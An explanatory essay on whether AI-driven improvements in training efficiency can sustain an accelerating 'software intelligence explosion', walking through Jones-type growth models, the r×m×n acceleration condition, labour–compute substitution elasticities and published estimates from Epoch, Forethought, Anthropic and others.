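# Can AI-driven gains in pretraining and compute efficiency sustain an accelerating research loop?

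## How AI research could feed back on itself

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which can then help more. Companies that build large AI models now use them for much of their programming and some of their experimental work. Some of this work makes training more efficient, so a company gets a more capable model from the same computer chips, and that model can take on more of the research. Researchers, forecasters and the companies themselves disagree about whether the cycle can keep speeding up without ever more people and chips.

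In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, since that is an intellectual task too. The machines it designed would be even better designers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes Good's conclusion that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the conclusion holds only if designers improve faster than the next design gets harder, and the argument alone cannot settle whether they do.

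### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The web guide *Understanding AI* compares this to a loop in a computer program, with a slight adjustment on every pass. Engineers track the average error, which they call the training loss.

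Post-training then adapts the pretrained model to particular tasks and teaches it to behave acceptably. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores.

Both stages use compute, the arithmetic that chips perform. A large final training run can occupy a company's best chips for months, so researchers first try their ideas on smaller models. They might change the network's design, filter the data differently, or alter the rule that adjusts the parameters. The compute used for these trials is called experiment compute, and it comes from the same chips the company needs for final runs and for serving customers.

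### The research loop

A researcher or engineer with an idea for a new training method writes code to test it, runs the experiment, judges the result and, if the gain looks real, builds the method into the next model. Toner and colleagues divide this work roughly by job title. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide which ideas get compute, while research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. AI took over engineering tasks first.

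Automation has gone furthest in coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude, the company's family of models, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. AI also creates and grades training material. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, the practice problems on which models train.

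AI is also strong at running experiments towards a target that someone else has set. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Comparing the models with each other and with a skilled person is more informative.

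Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

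AI systems now also propose and test their own ideas in some projects, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reported in November 2026. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### Training efficiency and effective compute

To follow what the loop produces, researchers need a measure of better methods that is separate from the number of chips. Training efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability: if a model took 100 units of compute last year and an equally good one takes 50 now, efficiency has doubled. Many papers call this growth "algorithmic progress". A compute multiplier is a single improvement described in the same terms, and effective compute combines methods with hardware:

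effective compute = physical compute × training efficiency

Suppose training a model of a certain quality takes 100 units of compute, and a researcher finds a 4x efficiency multiplier. The company can now train an equally good model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a better model that would have needed 400 units under the old method.

Multipliers combine by multiplication. If the same company then finds a 2x improvement and a 1.5x improvement, the total is 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12, and its 100 physical units do the work of 1,200. Small gains compound too, so ten improvements of 10 per cent each come to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6x. This arithmetic assumes that the improvements are independent. Two methods that both save compute by discarding the same useless data will together give less than the product of their separate gains. Four times the effective compute also does not mean a model four times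 as capable. The dispute over diminishing returns to pretraining is about how much capability the extra compute adds.

The 100-unit example comes from an Anthropic video for investors, in which co-founder Tom Brown explains the company's approach to compute. Anthropic made the video for its roadshow, the round of presentations before a company first sells shares to the public. The roadshow opened on 10 November 2026 with the aim of raising $64 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal*). The example reached many readers through the weblog of the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who found no official transcript and made the published one with speech-recognition software.

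One of Brown's two claims is that multipliers "build on each other", with each new one having a positive effect on those before it. In the plain sense, this means that the gains multiply. A 2x improvement adds 100 units for a company with 100 units of effective compute, but 400 for a company that has already used a 4x multiplier to turn those 100 units into 400. Such stacking yields exponential growth, but at a constant rate. A company that finds one 2x multiplier every year goes from 100 units to 200, 400 and then 800, doubling every year.

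Brown also forecast that, as Anthropic approaches RSI, Claude will discover multipliers "entirely by itself" and their number will grow "faster and faster". That would be acceleration, because the time between doublings would shrink. The transcribed passage contains no count of multipliers and no record of how quickly Anthropic has found them, so it offers no evidence that the interval is shrinking. The forecast was also part of Anthropic's pitch to investors, and the company's business plan depends on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration document for the share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that "closing the loop" is the core of that plan.

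### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI is improving itself may mean any of four things:

- Assistance: AI does useful work in AI research.
- A one-time speed-up: because of AI, research moves at a higher pace than before, and then stays at that pace.
- Full automation: AI systems carry out every step of the research, with no need for people.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps getting faster while outside inputs, such as people and chips, stay fixed.

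People can agree about what AI does in a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun, because they define the term differently. The AI Security Institute uses it for full automation, and Anthropic for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. OpenAI sees "early signs" of RSI in present systems, according to the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI*. Linch (2026) goes further in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* and places the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of RSI.

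AI assistance may not speed up research much overall, because the steps it accelerates may not be the ones holding the work back. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the steps that aren't accelerated limit the overall speed-up. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its original time, a speed-up of about 3.6x. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 5x. Anthropic ran into this problem as Claude wrote more code and human review of that code became a bottleneck.

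A one-time speed-up can be large without leading to a further one. Suppose training efficiency used to double every twelve months and, with AI's help, now doubles every six. If it keeps doubling every six months, progress is twice as fast but no longer accelerating. For acceleration to continue, the models produced by the faster research must help enough to shorten the interval again, even though the easy discoveries have already been made. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, distinguishes a speed-up from continuing acceleration. Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, interprets the evidence as showing that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress dramatically, but the subtitle attaches the condition "If acceleration compounds" to the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year.

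Anthropic is less careful on this point in its own essay. It argues that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, a conservative reading of the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each researcher can steer far more work than before. That supports a speed-up, but not compounding without limit. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still do 5 per cent of the work, and do it no faster, Amdahl's law caps the overall speed-up at 20x. A 20x gain would transform the industry, but exceeding it would require either faster human judgement or AI that can replace that judgement.

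Fully automating AI research would remove the human bottleneck but leave the others. In the scenario Toner and colleagues call "fizzle", AI does a growing share of the research, but its results from a given amount of compute are too small to drive further improvement, and capabilities level off. For example, suppose each halving of the compute needed for training doubles the rate at which AI systems do research, but the next halving takes three times as much work as the last. Progress then slows even if the laboratory is fully automated. The workshop's participants also considered an "expanding pie", in which research is not fully automated because it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, but progress may still be very rapid.

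### The software loop and the money loop

Better models can lead to still better models in two ways. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, which raise the effective compute of the chips a company already has, and the resulting models look for further methods. In the money loop, better models earn more revenue, which the company spends on more chips to train better models.

The claim that acceleration could sustain itself with outside inputs fixed applies only to the software loop. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this loop could keep speeding up. They consider two obstacles: finding better algorithms may itself need fast-growing compute, and each new system takes time to train. Those who expect the loop to work are alarmed by how fast it could be. A company can copy a better training method onto all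 its machines as soon as it has tested it, whereas chip factories and power stations take years to build.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between the systems that think up experiments and the experiments. By late August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using roughly $600 worth of AI a day, up from almost nothing in February, according to a company chart that Willison describes.

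The money loop is already running. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 1,200 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of about $17 billion. Revenue would have to keep growing for a long time to cover that, and Mowshowitz reports that growth slowed to 45 per cent over the third quarter. Investors make up the difference for now, so the loop depends on their expectations as well as on sales. It also depends on the supply of chips and electricity, which can expand only slowly even with more money.

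AI can sometimes do software work that makes more hardware usable. Brown told investors that moving Claude onto a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026 Mythos got Claude running on chips from AMD, a new supplier for Anthropic, in three days with almost no human help. This widened the range of chips Anthropic could buy and use, though it didn't create any new ones. Gains like this make the two loops hard to tell apart from outside, because a company whose chips, revenue and methods all improve in the same year can release better models at a faster rate even if its software loop would be slowing down on fixed hardware.

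## What growth models say the loop requires

The software loop speeds up only if AI adds to research faster than research gets harder. Most models of self-improving AI start from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which accounts for research getting harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the Jones model to AI and extends it one step at a time.

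### When ideas get harder to find

In the Jones model, the pace of progress depends on how much research people do and on how much they have already discovered. For AI, with A standing for training efficiency and R for research effort:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, quadrupling efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it.

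A fixed research staff therefore makes slower and slower progress whenever β is above zero. To hold growth steady, effort has to rise fast enough to cancel the growing difficulty. That happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, and rearranging gives the return to research:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

If r is 1.5, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency, multiplying it by about 2.8. Researchers can estimate r from two historical growth rates without knowing λ or β separately, if growth has been fairly steady.

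Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate, according to work that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI research is similar, a laboratory with a fixed staff and no help from AI would slow down. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* disputes how much this evidence proves and warns against relying too heavily on Jones-type models. It argues that ideas can run out for any one product while entrepreneurs keep replacing it with a new one that still has easy improvements left. In AI, the equivalent would be a new training method that researchers adopt as the old one is exhausted.

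### Adding AI as a researcher

The next step is to let AI contribute to research effort. Suppose training efficiency rises by 1 per cent while the chips and the human staff stay the same. AI capability rises by n per cent, and each per cent of capability adds m per cent to research effort. (Economists call such percentage responses elasticities.) The extra effort raises the growth rate of A by λ × m × n per cent, and the growing difficulty of research lowers it by β per cent. Growth accelerates if the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by β gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive:

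r × m × n > 1

The loop accelerates only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to training efficiency. If the product is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. If it is below 1, growth slows unless people or chips are added from outside the loop.

The existence of a feedback loop therefore does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Better computer chips already power better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes, but this has not led to runaway progress in chip design.

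### Full automation with fixed chips

The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the research. Let A stand for a company's level of software, including how well its models do research. Suppose the company has a fixed stock of chips and gets twice as much research effort from its AI systems whenever A doubles. Then m × n equals 1, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1. This is because the growth rate in the Jones equation is proportional to A^(λ(1−1/r)) when R is proportional to A.

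The table takes λ as 1, which means no loss from duplicated work, and a first doubling that lasts four months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of each doubling, compared with the last | takes 19% longer | the same | 12% faster |
| Length of the first five doublings, in months | 4.0, 4.8, 5.7, 6.7, 8.0 | 4.0 each | 4.0, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5 |
| Total gain after one year | 6x | 8x | 11x |
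| Total gain after two years | 21x | 64x | about 590x |

At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 37 months in the model. No real system can do this, so one of the model's assumptions must fail first, most likely that r stays constant. After one year, however, the accelerating and slowing cases differ by less than a factor of two. An error in measuring efficiency could easily hide that difference, and by the time it was obvious, the accelerating laboratory would be far ahead.

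### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson base their estimate on the past productivity of human researchers, assuming that automated researchers would face the same diminishing returns. They think the best data come from image recognition, where the research organisation Epoch AI compared growth in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. In other areas, its central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems.

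Eth and Davidson raised their range to between 1 and 4 because the image-recognition data leave out gains from better post-training and new capabilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which researchers in a loop with fixed hardware would not have. The final range includes values well below and well above 1.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden went through the adjustments one by one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

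| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition data, unadjusted | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines that open up new easy ideas | 1.7 |
| AI and people use up more of the easy ideas before full automation | 1.2 |

The outcome depends on the first adjustment, which treats one doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Without the factor of two, and with the other steps unchanged, r is about 0.6 and the loop slows down.

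*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to trading ability for numbers in this way, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper. Its alternative model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it has taken over. In this model, even a huge gain in efficiency doesn't help with the tasks AI still can't do.

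### How large a burst could be

Davidson and Houlden also simulated what happens after full automation. Their simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, because the systems would duplicate some work and share a fixed amount of experiment compute.

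They drew r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and made it fall steadily as software approaches its limits. They placed those limits between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first fully automated system, an estimate they say involves much guesswork. The simulation gave about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance for ten years.

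"Three years of progress" means three years at the recent pace, when both chips and software were improving. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to software. With chips fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to advance six times as fast as before. The median initial speed-up of 8x is enough to achieve this without further acceleration, and about 60 per cent of their range for the initial speed-up lies above 6x. The 60 per cent result therefore depends mostly on a large initial jump that doesn't fade quickly.

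Acceleration contributes less than the worked example might suggest. Davidson and Houlden discount extra labour twice, once because some work is duplicated and once because research needs experiments as well as thinking. At their median values, the exponent λ in the growth formula drops from 1 to 0.3, and with r at 1.2 each doubling is only about 3.5 per cent faster than the last. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require software to improve at an average of 20 times its old pace, so the result depends more on r staying high and the limits being far away.

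Making the company train each new generation of models from scratch barely changed the result. Letting AI speed up research gradually before full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to about 32 per cent, though that version also started with a higher r and more room for improvement. Forethought presents the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

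An r below 1 also allows a large temporary speed-up, because r determines whether each doubling takes longer than the one before, while the length of the first doubling depends on the initial jump. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, full automation cuts the doubling time to one month and r is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, each 35 per cent longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which they compare to the present yearly gain from software and hardware together. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a similar calculation, also with r at 0.7 and no added compute, that gave 3.5 years of progress in the first year. Evidence that r is below 1 would make a runaway loop unlikely, but it would not rule out a year of extraordinarily fast progress at one company.

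### Checking the condition against today's AI

AI does not yet do all the research, so how strongly research effort responds to AI capability has to be estimated separately. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this in September 2026, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one score.

The model uses a return to research of 1, because training efficiency, research staff and experiment compute had each roughly tripled every year. It estimates the effect of efficiency on capability from how ECI scores rise with training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. Each doubling of training efficiency then adds about 4.5 ECI points.

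If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency must also double research effort for the next doubling to come as quickly. The 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so under this growth model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

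To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not conclusively found that AI made engineers faster at all. For the later model, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x. Spread over 16 points, a 4x gain is about 9 per cent per point. That brings r × m × n to about 0.56, so the loop does not sustain itself. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have required an uplift of about 12x over the same 16 points.

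The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their uplift, and even an accurate figure would overstate the gain in research effort, which depends on experiment compute as well as people's work. The comparison also mixes two models, because the survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview while the 16 points extend to Opus 4.8.

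The most recent points may have added far more than the average point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An AI system that completes half of a task may save little time if a person has to check and finish it, while one that completes nearly all of it can take over the task. If the whole 4x gain came from the last nine of the 16 points, the recent rate would already be at the threshold.

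The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year when measured across all of training. With research effort still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation leaves out this growth because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on internal AI coding.

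That spending would also allow a separate check on how strongly research effort responds to capability. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, this response equals the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of the value of better models relative to more copies. Somewhat dated estimates put this measure at 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. Even at 0.3, about half of all research spending would have to go to running AI researchers to reach the threshold.

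The calculation also leaves out several ways in which the loop could weaken or strengthen:

- Experiments may hold research back as AI labour becomes plentiful. The evidence on how well labour can replace compute is inconclusive: Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model.
- Some training methods help only at large scale. If most improvements are like this, a laboratory with fixed chips can't make full use of them.
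- AI can make models cheaper to run as well as to train, so a company gets more AI researchers from the same chips. This second loop could tip the balance even if the main one falls short, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is weak at present.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said the most uncertain link was how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress. They did not think the evidence for any bottleneck was strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers matter, because plausible changes to any of them change the result.

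### Growth spurts

The three numbers in the condition can change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then slows, because AI will help with some parts of training more than others.

Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts total compute from 1 to 0.55, a gain of 1.8x. Making it a thousand times more efficient cuts the total to just over 0.5. The gain can never exceed 2x because the other process still uses its original half, the same limit that Amdahl's law places on a partly automated project. While efficiency is rising quickly, however, the measured growth rate may make it look as though the loop has started to sustain itself.

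A component can also approach a limit on how much it can improve. If kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic, already reach 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, research can make them at most twice as fast. Other methods have improved by factors of thousands and may improve further.

AI is likely to help most with work whose results a computer can check using little compute, such as making a program run faster. Testing a new network design, by contrast, requires compute-heavy training runs. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that quickly takes all the fruit within its reach, after which running it longer yields little. A better agent reaches higher, so each new model could bring another burst of progress.

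Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by asking whether a small improvement in AI research ability leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next development cycle. The answer depends on a "reproduction number":

reproduction number = recursive gain × share passed on ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The recursive gain is the amount by which an improvement in AI raises later research productivity. The share passed on is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, integration and training and reaches the next model. Improvements grow from cycle to cycle if the gain multiplied by the share is above 1, and shrink toward zero if it is below 1.

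The formula for the reproduction number does not include the underlying speed of research. A company can make very rapid progress by hiring more people or buying more chips while its reproduction number stays below 1, and progress at another company can still look ordinary after its number passes 1. A steep capability curve is therefore weak evidence that AI is driving its own improvement.

Development time also limits how fast the loop can run, because an improvement can't feed back until it is part of a working successor, however fast the research goes. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, an advantage takes at least ten months to double.

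In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 but soon falls back because research gets harder near the limits of current methods. AI still reaches a level meant to represent broad general competence in about 13 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. Nobody has measured the recursive gain, so Burtsev chose values to illustrate the mechanism, and these timelines are not forecasts. The scenario shows that a short spurt can have lasting effects. A breakthrough that opened up a new set of methods could start another spurt.

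### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs only the capabilities that improve AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". A laboratory's models could become superhuman at making training code efficient without getting much better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Training efficiency would then accelerate while economic growth hardly changed.

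This could happen if the broad tasks depend on scarce data. Software offers abundant practice problems that a computer can grade, but many other kinds of work do not. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and that the narrow one would also reach mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check.

The separation may not last. A narrow system working on training efficiency might discover a method that learns well from very little data, which would help with the broad tasks too. But if further research progress requires good judgement about which ideas are worth testing, a lack of broad capability would eventually slow the narrow loop. A single capability score like ECI can't distinguish these cases, because it may rise for reasons that have little to do with research.

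### Adding the money loop

Everything so far has held chips fixed. To include the money loop, Cunningham and colleagues add two terms to the condition:

core loop + money for training + money for research > 1

The core loop is still r × m × n. The training term is how strongly revenue responds to capability, multiplied by how strongly capability responds to more training compute and data. The research term covers the chips bought with the extra revenue to run experiments and AI researchers.

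The terms are added together, so loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it in combination. The core loop contributes about 0.56, so the two money terms would have to contribute 0.44 for the total to reach 1. Estimating those two terms requires five more elasticities, most of which have little direct evidence behind them. The formula also assumes that the supply of usable chips grows in proportion to spending, which would not hold if chip prices rose or electricity ran short.

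In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend this reasoning to an "innovation network", in which progress in one area of research makes other areas more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in a finite time, within six years. So little automation was enough elsewhere because modest contributions from the other sectors can offset diminishing returns in software. The researchers found that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, but sceptics dispute that it will.

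Laboratories can also strengthen each other's loops. In Burtsev's model, two laboratories that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 could not sustain acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined reproduction number is 1.1, which is above the threshold. Improvements spread between companies through published papers, staff who change employers and shared software tools, so the industry could pass the threshold even if no company would on its own.

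## Whether scarce compute would stop the loop

The growth models mostly treat research effort as a single quantity, but AI research combines thinking with experiments. Researchers seldom know whether a change to training will help until they have trained a model with it. If AI multiplies the supply of ideas while the number of chips stays the same, most ideas will have to wait to be tested. AI could shorten the wait by discarding weak ideas and designing more informative experiments. Sceptics answer that this helps only until the experiments are as informative as they can be. After that, they argue, a company with a fixed number of chips slows down, because each new discovery takes more experiments than the last.

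### How well labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. The company can easily replace one input with the other if σ is high, but if σ is zero it needs them in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs one driver for each bus on the road.

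The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function, so called because σ stays the same however much of each input the company uses:

research effort = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is experiment compute, L is labour (human or AI), and a is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by ten without any new chips. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8x. More labour adds almost nothing after that, because effort can never pass 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2x. Higher elasticities give very different results:

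| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10x labour | Effort with 1,000x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | none |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x | none |

These figures flatter the AI researchers slightly, since they assume that running them takes no chips away from experiments.

Whitfill and Wu work out when the loop would accelerate in a fully automated laboratory. If σ is above 1, it accelerates when the return to research, r, is above 1, as in the simpler growth model. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and the loop can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have produced runaway progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

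The result also depends on the relative weights of compute and labour. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated compute's weight at about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. If σ is 1, that weight cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all of their central estimates of r below 1. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that making researchers 1.6x as productive would speed up AI progress by about 1.2x, which corresponds to a labour weight of roughly 0.4.

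Sceptics have borrowed estimates of the elasticity from other industries. Tom Davidson examines these estimates in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If the same figure applied to AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute, research on fixed chips could never go more than five or six times as fast, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. Across the estimates Davidson reports, the maximum speed-up ranges from about 2x to about 100x.

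### What company data show

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of how well compute and labour substitute for each other in AI research. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, cheap chips would have been of limited use without more people, and companies would have spent a growing share of their budgets on staff.

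For every 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute, companies' research compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent. This elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) would make compute a weak bottleneck, because research labour could substitute for it.

The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the best models grow, tests on models of a given size may become less informative, so researchers would need experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Companies still kept shifting spending from wages to compute, as they would if researchers could not replace large experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin of error comfortably includes zero, which would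 mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Missing data weakens the second result most. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on reports of OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimates would still hold if the true ratio were different but constant. But the second version defines the number of large experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so under this assumption the regression contains no variation in that number between companies or over time. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

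The first result is sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only the years from 2020 onwards lowers the elasticity to 1.49. Calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar. Even at 0.89, the ceiling would be above 300x with equal weights, so the ceiling would matter only late in an acceleration.

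The first version has the better data, but Whitfill and Wu note that if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed the answer completely. Neither version separates researchers from sales and office staff or allows for workers who are smarter or faster instead of more numerous. Companies also bought chips for reasons unrelated to the price of labour, such as serving a fast-growing number of customers. With only four companies, whose spending nearly all rose together, a regression can't separate these explanations.

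### How companies divide their research compute

Epoch AI used press reports of documents shown to OpenAI's investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About $500 million of that, or roughly 10 per cent, went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models it never released.

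Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's research compute budget and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the uncertain cost of its video models and would be about 12 per cent without them. All these figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

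The split casts doubt on the one-third ratio. If Epoch is right, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other research as on final runs, rather than a third as much. The gap may come from accounting, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company counts as "training" and what it counts as "research".

A company could free little compute for research by cancelling its final training runs. If OpenAI had cancelled all of them in 2024 and given the chips to its researchers, their compute would have grown by only about 11 per cent. The chips that serve customers are a larger reserve. In 2025 OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Switching off its products would therefore have roughly doubled the compute available for research, but it could have done this only once, and it would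 have ended the company's sales.

### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

Davidson doubts that AI research is as constrained as a factory. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model before building a large one, and factories have no equivalent. Studies of factories also cover only small changes in the balance between workers and machines, so a thousandfold increase in AI labour is far outside the range over which economists have tested the formula.

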